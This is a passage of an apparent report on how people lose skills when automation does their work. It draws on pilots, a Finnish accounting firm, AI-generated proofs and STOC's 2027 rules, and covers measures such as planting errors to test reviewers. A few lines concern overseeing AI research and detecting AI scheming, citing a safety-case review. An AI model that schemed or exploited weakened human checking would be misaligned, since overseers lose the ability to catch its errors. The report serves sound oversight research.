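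The case for more hand flying is still fairly good. Pilots who have practised recently tend to fly more precisely, and research on other skills suggests that practice slows skill decline. But flying by hand while following the flight director's commands is probably not enough. Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots also practise without it, so that they have to read the instruments and decide what to do themselves.

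It is less clear how to keep pilots good at diagnosing faults. In Casner and colleagues' study, the seven pilots whose airlines at least sometimes had them practise with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when instruments failed. The researchers suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures. In an earlier NASA study that the auditors describe, pilots faced abnormal events both in the predictable form common in airline training and in less predictable conditions. The results suggested that responses learned in training might not carry over to real flights. BEA similarly criticised simulator exercises in which pilots know roughly what is coming.

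Teaching pilots to supervise more actively might also help, since it would give them practice on every flight. Casner and colleagues question how much it can help, because people find it hard to keep paying attention to a machine that almost never fails.

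## An accounting firm that lost a skill to its software

The software at an accounting firm in Finland almost never failed, and the staff stopped paying attention to how it worked. When the firm withdrew it in 2015, its accountants could no longer do the job properly by hand. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs these events from interviews. It examines the skill of a whole department, whereas the studies of pilots and endoscopists examined individual performance.

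### What the software did

The firm has nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units keeps the books for other companies. That work includes fixed-asset accounting, which covers things a company owns for years, such as buildings, machinery and cars. Accountants depreciate each asset, which means they record part of its cost as an expense in each year of its useful life.

In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount it claims for tax. In the first year of owning a €100,000 machine, for example, a company might record €10,000 of depreciation in its accounts but claim €25,000 for tax. The accountant must record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years. If such differences build up uncorrected across many assets, it becomes hard to find where a mismatch began. The law changes often and gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mainly by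 doing the work.

In 2008 the firm adopted a specialised program for this. Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the depreciation, allocated the differences and produced a report laid out like the tax office's own form. The program's maker updated it whenever the law changed. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Rinta-Kahila (2024) points out in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the program followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

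The firm did try to preserve the accountants' knowledge. It appointed one of them as "key user", who attended outside training and then taught the others. The program could also show how it had arrived at a figure.

### What the accountants could no longer do

In 2015 managers moved all of the firm's accounting to a single new system, which had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the firm expected them to cope because they were fixed-asset accountants.

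They had asked for certain features in the new system, but they couldn't list everything the old program did. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, quotes an accountant who recalled talk of a "luxury feature" that the firm left out. It turned out to be the function that allocated the depreciation differences. After the switch, nobody did this step by hand, because the accountants didn't know it was necessary.

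The tax agency and clients began to ask why the balance sheets didn't match. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to bring in consultants from the program's maker, who traced the differences and produced correct tax reports.

The accountants had therefore lost some of their ability to judge the work as well as to do it. They sent out reports that lacked a required step and noticed nothing wrong.

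### How reliance and weaker checking fed each other

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a pattern from management theory called "shifting the burden". People treat a problem with a quick remedy that gradually makes them less able to use a lasting one, as when someone short of sleep relies on coffee. The accountants could make their tedious work easier by leaving it to the program or by getting better at it, which meant following each step, keeping up with tax law and checking the results.

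For each accountant, the proposed circle works like this:

1. The work is tedious and difficult, so she leaves it to the program.
2. The program gets it right, so she stops worrying about it.
3. She pays less attention to the steps, learns less about changes in the law and checks fewer reports.
4. She forgets some of what she knew and doesn't learn the new rules.
5. Doing the work by hand would now be harder, which gives her another reason to rely on the program.

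The interviews support the middle steps well. The accountants rarely used the function that showed how the program had reached a figure. Amy (all names are pseudonyms) often stopped listening during internal training because the program would apply the new rules anyway. Mary pasted the program's prepared answers into her replies to the tax office without thinking much about them. Both were legally responsible for clients' records.

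There is less evidence that losing skill made the accountants rely on the program more. Interviewees said that reports were hard to check without understanding the process, which would encourage people to take them on trust. But the program had done most of the work from the start, so there was little more to hand over as the accountants' skills declined. Their growing trust in a reliable program might explain most of what happened, even if their loss of skill did not increase their reliance on it.

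A similar vicious circle involved the managers. The program freed the accountants for other work. The managers saw the savings and heard no complaints, so they had little reason to spend more on training. They required only the key user to attend outside courses, though they encouraged the others to go. Nobody tested the accountants' skills. With less pressure to keep up, the accountants became more comfortable relying on the program, and the firm's knowledge became concentrated in a few people.

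The firm had meant the accountants to stay in control while the program carried out the work. In *Implementation of Automation as Distributed Cognition in Knowledge Work Organizations*, Asatiani, Penttinen and colleagues (2019) argue that the program gradually took over control as well. It could interpret the rules, keep up with the law and check its own reports, so the accountants could stop supervising it without causing errors.

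The program's explanations may have made this easier. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the accountants felt safer relying on the program because they knew they could look up its reasoning, though they seldom did. The mini-papers that Anthropic's agents wrote in August 2026 could likewise make researchers feel safer relying on the agents, even if they don't read the papers.

### Why nobody noticed while the software ran

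The work improved by the measures the firm had. The tax office had often raised errors and unclear items in the accountants' reports, but it rarely did after the firm introduced the program, and the auditors had no complaints. Penttinen told Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating…*, that the system was in a way "too perfect". If the program had failed more often, correcting it would have given the accountants practice and shown them what they had forgotten.

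The accountants weren't worried. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, said there had been no danger because the program worked. According to the researchers' summary of the interviews, the possibility of losing skills did come up, but nobody acted on it.

Carol, who ran the unit, knew fixed-asset accounting well and was surprised by how little the accountants knew. When she asked one where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report. A manager could have asked that question in any year and learned more from the answer than from the reports.

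People sometimes do notice that they are losing a skill. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed cancer specialists through their first year with an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans. Planning became 15% faster and the usual measures looked good, but after a few months staff made remarks such as "My intuition is rusting", and one specialist admitted approving plans too quickly. These are personal impressions and may overstate or understate the change. But the specialists still had to review and adjust the plans, so they had more chances than the accountants to notice that judging the work had become harder.

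### How the firm relearned the skill

The key user was unhappy with the decision to withdraw the program and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining expertise. Carol still understood the work. John, the accountants' team leader, had done it by hand before, but he included himself when he said that "our skills had eroded". Otherwise, the knowledge was mostly outside the firm, with the program's maker.

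The accountants studied the law and the program's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. They could still open old client records in the program, so they copied its forms into spreadsheets and worked out how it had calculated the figures. The firm ran workshops on example cases and made courses compulsory for the accountants. It also had them write manuals so that the knowledge would no longer depend on one person. Sue, who had previously done fixed assets alongside other accounting, now spent most of her time on them and disliked the change.

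By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues do not report whether or when they fully recovered. The firm later automated some of the work again, but according to Asatiani and colleagues it automated only repetitive tasks and left the accountants in control.

*AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what remains after organisations abandon AI systems, cites the firm as evidence that removing a system does not restore the skills it displaced. That is true, but the firm also shows that a group can rebuild such skills if it is willing to commit the resources. Rebuilding them took far longer than the quick relearning some Anthropic staff expected for themselves, partly because the accountants first had to discover what they didn't know.

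The accountants could also learn from the program's past reports, which were correct. An accountant who could reproduce one had probably understood the method. Alignment researchers trying to relearn how to judge experiments could go back to old papers and code, but they couldn't assume that an AI's past judgments were correct. If they worked for the company that built the AI, they also couldn't call an outside maker for help.

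### What a single case can show

The study is based on 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of whom worked at the firm. Only four had experienced the loss of skill themselves. The interviews began in November 2016, after things had gone wrong, and continued until 2020, so people were describing events from up to 12 years earlier. Nobody tested the accountants before, while or after they used the program.

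The two papers also differ on some facts. The firm used the program for seven years according to the 2023 paper, and for more than a decade according to the 2018 paper. In the 2023 paper, questions about the balance sheets began some months after the switch, while in the 2018 paper the firm had failed to allocate the differences for two years, though one accountant recalled noticing after one year. These differences don't cast doubt on the main events, but they make any estimate of how fast the skill faded or returned very rough.

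It is also unclear how much of the trouble came from lost skill. The accountants had often made errors before 2008, when they did the work by hand and their skills were in practice. After 2015 they had a harder job, a less helpful system and no key user. A skilled team would have made some mistakes too, and the researchers had no error rates from the two periods to compare. Still, a skilled team is unlikely to have left out the same basic step for every client.

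A single firm can't show how common this is. The researchers came across the case by chance while studying automation more generally, and Penttinen told Athow that organisations are usually reluctant to discuss such failures. There may be many similar firms that nobody has studied, and many others that use such software without losing skills they need. The researchers also presented their explanation to four people at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing. That makes it more plausible, but the four had read a summary beforehand and didn't test the explanation against their own records.

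Some would say the firm's real mistake was withdrawing a good program. According to Rinta-Kahila, the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought his team had simply become complacent. If the firm had kept the software, the lost skill might never have mattered. That view is reasonable for fixed-asset accounting, where the program's maker understood the rules and the tax office checked the results.

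The accounting firm's experience is less reassuring for alignment research, because an AI system may make errors while people are still using it. Reviewers who had stopped checking its work would miss those errors even if nobody withdrew the system. The accounting case can't show how many they would miss, because the program made so few mistakes.

### How a group can lose a skill without anyone feeling it

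The firm lost its skill in several ways at once. Sue had known how to do the work but became unsure of it. Amy had never done it by hand, according to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, so she never acquired the skill ("never-skilling"), although the 2023 paper describes her as having experience with standard cases. Amy also said the accountants hadn't known about the missing step. The key user kept the skill but left for another job.

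None of them had much reason to feel a loss at the time. Sue didn't need the skill, Amy had no earlier ability to compare herself with, and the key user hadn't lost anything. If the firm had tested each accountant every year, only Sue's results would have declined. To see the whole loss, the firm would have had to test the group without the program and compare its results with what the 2008 group could do.

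*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) extends this idea to whole professions. It argues that AI lets junior staff be productive without developing deep expertise, and that each employer counts this as a gain in efficiency. Superficial checks still work as people lose the knowledge needed for deeper ones, so confidence stays high until a crisis. The argument is theoretical, but the accounting firm fits it well. Its accountants could still see that a report looked like the tax form long after they had lost the ability to tell whether its figures were complete.

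Something similar could happen at an AI company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how teams could start by using AI for code review, testing and documentation, and eventually let it write most new software or run much of their AI research. Each step could be sensible for the person taking it. One researcher might stop reading transcripts because a colleague understands the test, but that colleague may have begun to rely on an AI summary, and the person who built the test may have left. The team's reports would look the same as before. At the accounting firm, clients and the tax agency eventually noticed that the figures didn't match, but if a safety assessment leaves out something important, there may be no outside figures to check it against.

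## Theoretical computer science after AI proofs

Theoretical computer scientists can check AI's work in a way the Finnish accountants couldn't. A program can confirm that every step of a proof is valid, even if nobody understands it. In the autumn of 2026 AI systems settled several of the field's best-known open questions, and many of the proofs came with this kind of check. Even so, researchers were uneasy that people could now publish results they didn't understand, and STOC, one of the field's two leading conferences, changed its rules.

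Nobody has measured whether theorists are getting worse at judging proofs, but the field shows what people still have to judge after a machine establishes that a result is correct.

### What AI proved and what people did next

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, so theorists expect that no fast algorithm can do it.

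Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs and that the race to understand them had just begun. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She recognised a completely new construction in the proof, but found much of the text unclear and complained that it named earlier work without explaining it. Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that another theorist, Lance Fortnow, asked Claude for a more readable version and got one. The computer check covers only the formal proof, so anyone who learns the argument from Claude's version still has to judge whether Claude explained it correctly.

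Another AI proof refuted the 3SUM hypothesis. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and theorists had assumed that for n numbers this takes roughly n² steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP…* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) showed that about n^1.9992 steps are enough. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors understood it well enough to simplify and strengthen it.

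Some theorists worked out which ideas in the proofs were new. One of OpenAI's results concerns how many colours are needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. Mathematicians knew that the answer was 5, 6 or 7, and OpenAI ruled out 5. The proof showed that any colouring with five colours would lead to a more regular one, and that no such regular colouring exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, explained that mathematicians had studied similar colourings before, but had not used them to rule out every colouring. Gasarch had guessed that the AI had searched for a complicated arrangement of points, because Aubrey de Grey had ruled out 4 in 2018 with an arrangement of 1,581.

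### What a proof checker does

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, checked these proofs. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's exact notation. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results by fixed rules of logic, and it rejects the whole proof if one step fails. The check doesn't depend on how persuasive the argument sounds or who wrote it.

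Lean can check proofs that are far too long for a person to check. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Someone reading one line per second, day and night, would need about 200 days to finish it.

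Lean finds invalid steps more reliably than any human reviewer, and it doesn't get worse when people stop practising. This is the clearest case of a machine replacing one part of evaluative skill. But OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for only some of its 372 results, so the others need to be checked another way.

### What Lean leaves to people

Somebody has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Gasarch worries less about bugs in Lean than about mistakes in translating a theorem into it, which could lead Lean to verify a different theorem. For example, Lean evaluates 3 - 5 as 0 in the natural numbers, so a formula that was supposed to allow negative values may become much easier to prove. The formal theorem's assumptions may also contradict each other. Lean will then accept a proof of any conclusion, because nothing can satisfy the assumptions.

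A person can find such mistakes by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. But they need to know the subject well enough to notice a wrong definition, and it is unclear how long they would keep that knowledge if they stopped proving theorems themselves.

Gasarch also cites Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that a Lean version did not match the proof written in ordinary language. If the Lean version states the theorem correctly, the theorem is still true, but people who study the written proof may be learning an argument that Lean never checked. Gasarch notes that Lean has a good track record, though he thinks the field is now in a situation it has not faced before. He expects people to read and understand the proofs eventually, and to fix them where necessary.

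Lean also can't determine whether a result matters. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would save only about 1% of the steps, even if each step took no longer than before. The result matters because theorists had used the 3SUM hypothesis as a standard assumption when arguing that other problems are hard, and someone now has to work out which of those arguments still hold.

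On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released correct proofs of VP≠VNP, an algebraic relative of the P≠NP conjecture. The figures in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) show that Anthropic proved the stronger bound, but that doesn't settle which proof other researchers can learn more from.

People also have to choose what to work on next. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) wants mathematicians to decide what should happen to mathematics instead of asking what will happen, as if they were spectators. Mathematicians who choose a dull question mostly waste time, but an alignment team that chooses the wrong question may fail to examine a real danger.

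### Why alignment researchers can't rely on such a checker

Most claims in alignment research can't be stated in Lean. To prove that an AI system is not scheming, researchers would first need an exact definition of scheming in terms of the system's internal calculations, and nobody has one. They could prove theorems about a simplified mathematical model of the system, but would then have to judge whether the real system resembles it closely enough. Benchmarks can sometimes replace human judgment of a particular method, as in Anthropic's August experiment, but people still have to judge the benchmarks.

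Theorists can also take their time understanding a result. If Lean accepts the proof of a correctly stated theorem, the theorem is true even if nobody can explain the proof until months later. But a developer deciding whether to deploy a model has to rely on what people understand about its safety at the time.

Most experimental sciences are closer to alignment research in this respect, because scientists have to test their hypotheses in the world. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck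 moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

These are scientists' own estimates, and Google sells AI. A longer backlog suggests that ideas are accumulating faster than many scientists can test them, which could leave less time for each result. It doesn't mean that scientists check their results less carefully, and some may spend the hours they save on checking.

### The rules for STOC 2027

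Theorists can leave much of the checking to the proof assistant Lean, but they still have to choose which papers deserve attention. The STOC conference makes that choice for a large part of the field. Its paper selection committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone studies it. Authors who do this probably couldn't explain their result, answer questions about it or suggest what to study next.

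The committee is mainly concerned about authors who never learned the subject, which is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. After intense debate, its 99 members voted for five changes, which they describe as experiments.

| Rule | The committee's main reasons |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions | Keeps the number low enough for proper discussion |
| Submissions carry the authors' names | Authors should stand behind their work, and it is easier to avoid reviewers with conflicts of interest |
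| The organisers post all submissions publicly | Authors should submit finished papers, and reviewers can use AI without breaking confidentiality |
| An author explains each paper in a video | Authors should understand their result and be able to present it |
| Authors and reviewers may use AI, and should disclose how | AI can help with research, writing and checking |

STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without the new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665, about twice as many as before. The five-paper limit may have prevented a larger increase, but submissions still exceeded the expected range. Other conferences without STOC's package of rules also grew. SODA, another theory conference, received 50% more submissions than the year before, and submissions to the machine-learning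 conference ICLR rose from 20,000 to 60,000.

The videos run for 20 to 30 minutes. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author must appear on screen and give the talk personally, though AI may help with the slides. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering the paper's technical merits. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's assurance that it still mainly evaluates the paper.

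STOC's call for papers also allows the committee to reject a paper without full review if the writing is too unclear. The committee could therefore reject a correct proof of a major conjecture if the text was as hard to follow as Moshkovitz found the Unique Games proof.

The rules on reviewing changed too. For the 2026 conference, STOC let authors request comments from an AI tool that checked their mathematics, but did not pass the comments on to the committee. Reviewers for 2027 may use AI, provided it supports rather than replaces their judgment. The only safeguard is that each reviewer must describe how they used it. People who rely too heavily on AI don't always realise they are doing so, so these descriptions may not be very informative.

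### Objections to the rules

Fortnow goes through the rules one by one in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He accepts the five-paper limit but thinks it might hurt students whose advisers publish a lot, presumably because an adviser at the limit can't co-author another student's paper. He expects public posting to make some authors hold back early results until they can extend them, or use AI to extend them quickly.

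The video worries Fortnow more. He agrees that it will show whether at least one author understands the paper and will discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts. But he fears that it will put non-native English speakers at a disadvantage and add to unconscious bias. Named submissions could cause similar problems, although he never liked the anonymous reviewing that STOC introduced in 2023.

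Making the videos also takes time. Huiberts (2026) writes in *The STOC Video* that STOC has asked authors for recorded talks since 2020, at first because of COVID, and that she spends about half a week on hers. But she enjoys making polished videos, and the committee accepts a simple screen recording. Watching the videos would be manageable, because if the committee's 99 members divided 1,665 videos of 25 minutes, each member would have about seven hours to watch.

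A video is limited evidence of understanding because nobody can interrupt with a question. An author could memorize an AI-written script, although Fortnow thinks reviewers would easily notice. Only one author has to appear, so the others may understand very little of the proof. Explaining a correct proof also takes less skill than finding the flaw in a wrong one, and the rules include no test of whether authors can find such flaws.

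Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, sees no purpose in asking how authors used AI. As he understands it, the answer won't affect whether STOC accepts a paper, so authors have no reason to lie, but he can't see what anyone would do with the information. If a reviewer should check an AI-generated proof differently, he would like to know how. Fortnow, by contrast, would require a disclosure in every paper, even if it says only that the authors used no AI.

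There are no results yet on whether the rules work. The committee will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, and the conference takes place in June. Even then, it will be hard to tell the effects of the five rules apart, because they all began at the same time and applied to every submission.

The other leading conference, FOCS, hasn't decided what to do. *FOCS community survey*, by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, is open until 4 January 2027. It asks researchers whether they want similar rules, whether papers written with AI should have to meet a different standard, and whether an incomprehensible explanation is enough reason to reject a strong result.

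Clément Canonne, who is on the STOC committee, thinks theorists must settle what their field is for before they can answer such questions. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, Canonne (2026) asks whether society pays them to discover things, spread knowledge, train students or solve practical problems. If the purpose is only to discover what is true, it matters little whether an author understands a proof that Lean has accepted. If it is also to train people, a paper by someone who learned nothing from writing it achieves much less. Canonne tells senior researchers that they have a duty of care to students and junior colleagues and can't simply despair.

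### Judging job candidates

Universities have a similar difficulty when they hire. Fortnow (2026) points out in *How Will We Judge?* that AI makes it harder to tell what a candidate contributed to a paper, and that departments may end up rewarding good prompting or access to expensive models. Disclosures of AI use won't help much, because people will word them carefully once they affect careers. Recommendation letters used to help show what a candidate contributed, but AI now seems to write many of them.

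He recommends a proposal by a group of theory faculty under which hiring committees would consider any number of works a candidate produced before July 2026, but at most three produced since then, chosen by the candidate. Committees would also test candidates' understanding of these works more thoroughly than before, for example through a blackboard talk or a longer technical interview.

The cut-off date implies that a long list of recent papers is no longer good evidence of skill. The supervisor who saw no difference between the invented students Alice and Bob had the same problem. At the blackboard, the committee can ask about a skipped step or change an assumption and see what follows, but it can't do either with a recorded video. An alignment team could question its own members in the same way.

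Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European universities and funders already judge applicants on about three papers that the applicants choose, though the practice is far from universal. This should reduce the incentive to publish as much as possible, but an applicant could still submit three papers that AI wrote. The test of understanding is meant to address that problem. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could conduct the test, though he suspects departments would be uncomfortable with this.

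If hiring committees adopt such tests, young theorists will have a practical reason to understand the work they publish, much like the programming finalists in Yao's study.

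## Ways an alignment team could keep its ability to judge

An alignment team would have to test its researchers' understanding repeatedly, not only when hiring them, because a researcher who judged experiments well last year may have delegated most experiments to AI since then and lost some of that skill.

A team that only tries to keep its costs down may let its people lose the skill needed to judge AI research. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that weighs the cost of keeping people in practice against the harm from missed errors. The better its automated checker, the less human skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less of it. In their simulation, the organisation with the weakest of three checkers caught 86.8% of errors, and the one with the strongest caught 99.3%. But the organisation with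 the strongest checker had given up routine practice, and when the checkers first failed, its people caught 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the organisation with the weakest. These figures depend on settings that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because that is cheaper on average.

### Keeping researchers in practice

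*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists measures for preserving the skills of people who oversee AI agents. Most of the measures come from research on automation and on how people use computers, and they were not tested in the paper. The evidence for the measures an alignment team might choose comes mostly from work other than alignment research.

| Measure | Where the closest evidence comes from | Tested on researchers? |
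|---|---|---|
| Reserving some work to be done without AI | Airline pilots | No |
| Repeating a sample of AI experiments by hand | General research on how skills fade | No |
| Judging before seeing the AI's verdict | Crowd workers and clinicians | No |
| Explaining AI-made results aloud | Theorists' recorded talks for STOC 2027 | In use, no results yet |
| Training newcomers on work AI could do | Programmers, school students and medical trainees | No |
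| Planting errors | Baggage screeners and students searching for letters | Only on AI reviewers of research |

**Reserving work.** A researcher might run one small experiment each quarter without AI, from the first idea to the write-up. Nuclear power has a strict rule of this kind. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming, and every operator takes an annual operating test. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could adopt a similar rule for people who check AI's work, but require a minimum number of errors caught instead of hours worked.

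Reserving half a day a week for work without AI would take 10% of a researcher's time. Pilots who have flown by hand recently tend to fly more precisely, but nobody knows how much practice a researcher needs. People might also spend the reserved hours on their easiest tasks, or use AI anyway, as a third of the comparison group did in an early test run of Shen and Tamkin's programming trial. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes restoring the lost practice as a straightforward remedy for deskilling in principle. It also calls deskilling the most visible kind of harm, because people start to fail assessments they used to pass. Nobody ran such assessments at the Finnish accounting firm, and the loss of skill went unnoticed for years.

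**Repeating experiments.** A team could pick finished AI experiments at random and have someone rebuild each one without seeing the agent's code or result. This gives the person practice and can uncover errors. A second agent could also check the result by repeating the experiment, but no person would learn from it. A rough guide to the time needed is Anthropic's April experiment, for which two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods by hand. Four exercises of that size would take 56 person-days a year, about 2.5% of the working time of a team of ten.

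Repeating a small sample of experiments is more useful as practice than as a check. If a team repeated 20 experiments and found nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. Some experiments are also too large to repeat, and a busy team will be tempted to repeat easy ones instead.

**Judging first** means that a reviewer writes down a verdict before reading the AI's. In earlier experiments, this made people less likely to follow bad advice but sometimes slower to accept good advice. Mitchell and colleagues add that the written verdicts leave a record that a team can study later. The drawback is that the AI no longer shortens the review. A reviewer who knows the AI's verdict is coming may also write something perfunctory. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, although reviews would also take less time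 if the AI's work had improved.

**Explaining results aloud.** The person responsible for an AI-made result presents it to colleagues, who can interrupt, unlike viewers of a STOC video. They might ask which assumption the conclusion depends on, or what evidence would change the presenter's mind. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking both questions before important approvals. An hour's talk to four colleagues takes five person-hours, so a team would probably save these talks for results that affect a decision. The talks work badly if the listeners are out of practice too, because they won't know which step to question.

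### Training newcomers on work AI could do

Someone who joins after a team has delegated its experiments has no earlier skill to maintain. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that much research expertise is unwritten and that people acquire it by doing research. It notes that schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived, and recommends that students run experiments and reproduce known results even when a model has already predicted the outcome correctly. Known results suit beginners because a supervisor can check their answers.

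For a junior alignment researcher, the training could go like this:

1. Reproduce a small published experiment without AI, including the debugging.
2. Use AI to write the code for the next few experiments, but predict each result beforehand and explain any surprise.
3. Review experiments that contain planted flaws, and find out afterwards which ones they missed.
4. Delegate a type of experiment only after running one by hand and showing that they can find common flaws in it.

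Nobody has tested this sequence. Its first two steps follow from the programming trial, in which people learned from their own errors and from asking questions about the AI's code. The third step has some support from medicine. Simulators combined with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did, according to a review cited by Gan and Gan.

Such training would delay a newcomer's first useful work, perhaps by months, and newcomers would be tempted to cheat if their peers were publishing AI-run experiments in the meantime. The training might also teach skills that turn out not to matter. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a pilot project on writing exam questions with AI agents, and concludes that directing agents reskills researchers rather than deskilling them. On this view, researchers need training in writing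 specifications, analysing how systems fail and managing evaluations. The paper compares the change to the rise of bioinformatics in the 1990s, which combined biology with computing. But bioinformaticians still had to know biology, and the paper lists subject expertise among the skills needed to direct agents, so newcomers to alignment would still have to acquire it.

Experienced researchers can pass on part of their judgment in writing. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, and some had written down their own standards to guide AI agents. Junior researchers could study the same documents, but these cover only what senior people already knew to look for and could put into words. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers whose judgment doesn't keep up could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve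 work they can no longer judge. The survey covered what AI had made possible, so it doesn't measure how many developers are becoming hollow orchestrators.

### Fictional threats in airport baggage

To know whether any of this works, a team has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. It can do this by planting errors, a method with which airports have the longest experience. Threat image projection (TIP) software adds a picture of a gun, knife or explosive to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was fictional. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has tens of thousands of these images and regularly adds new ones based on intelligence, according to its *Covert Testing*.

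TIP measures each screener's catch rate, the share of inserted threats they report. Real threats are much too rare to provide one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists two further purposes: giving screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and making threats appear more often. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that TIP is mandatory in many countries, and that screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must take remedial training. It also describes earlier research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted TIP compared with those that had not, and in which screeners found the work more engaging.

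Planting errors achieves little if nobody studies the results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014 some airports had failed to report their TIP data, partly because of incompatible software. TSA had not looked for national trends in the data it did have. The agency also ran covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 it concluded that one programme's results were unreliable and that the true pass rates were probably lower than reported. It then hired a contractor to run independent tests. An alignment team that plants errors and scores its own performance could likewise overestimate how well it catches them.

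### Why people miss rare errors

People screening baggage also catch a smaller share of threats when threats are rare. In an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, 13 volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. They missed about 7% of the weapons when half the bags contained one and about 30% when 2% did, Wolfe told elEconomista. In another artificial baggage task, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, misses rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

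People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target if that kind is rare. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. A reviewer who often finds coding bugs could likewise be poor at noticing rare flaws in test design.

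*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but they were about as good at telling targets from other objects. Professional screeners and radiologists showed the effect about as strongly as novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average may be too high.

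This matters for alignment because AI errors should become rarer as the systems improve. With Wolfe's figures, people checking 1,000 bags would miss 35 weapons (7%) if 500 bags contained one, and six (30%) if only 20 did. Fewer weapons would get through in total, but people would miss a larger share of them. If reviewers who delegate catch a smaller share of errors, the cause could therefore be that errors are rarer, not that the reviewers have lost skill. To tell the two apart, a team has to keep the share of flawed cases the same each time it tests people.

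Judging an experiment is very different from searching an image. Some people miss rare targets in images because they get used to pressing the "nothing there" button and press it too soon, which should matter less to someone who spends hours on a review. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, rarity had a larger effect when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, perhaps because most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks instead begin to count milder cases as targets when clear ones become rare. Research reviewers rarely get such feedback, so they might start objecting to trivial errors as serious ones became rarer. Nobody has tested whether reviewers would do this or miss more of the serious errors.

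#### Whether planted errors make people more alert

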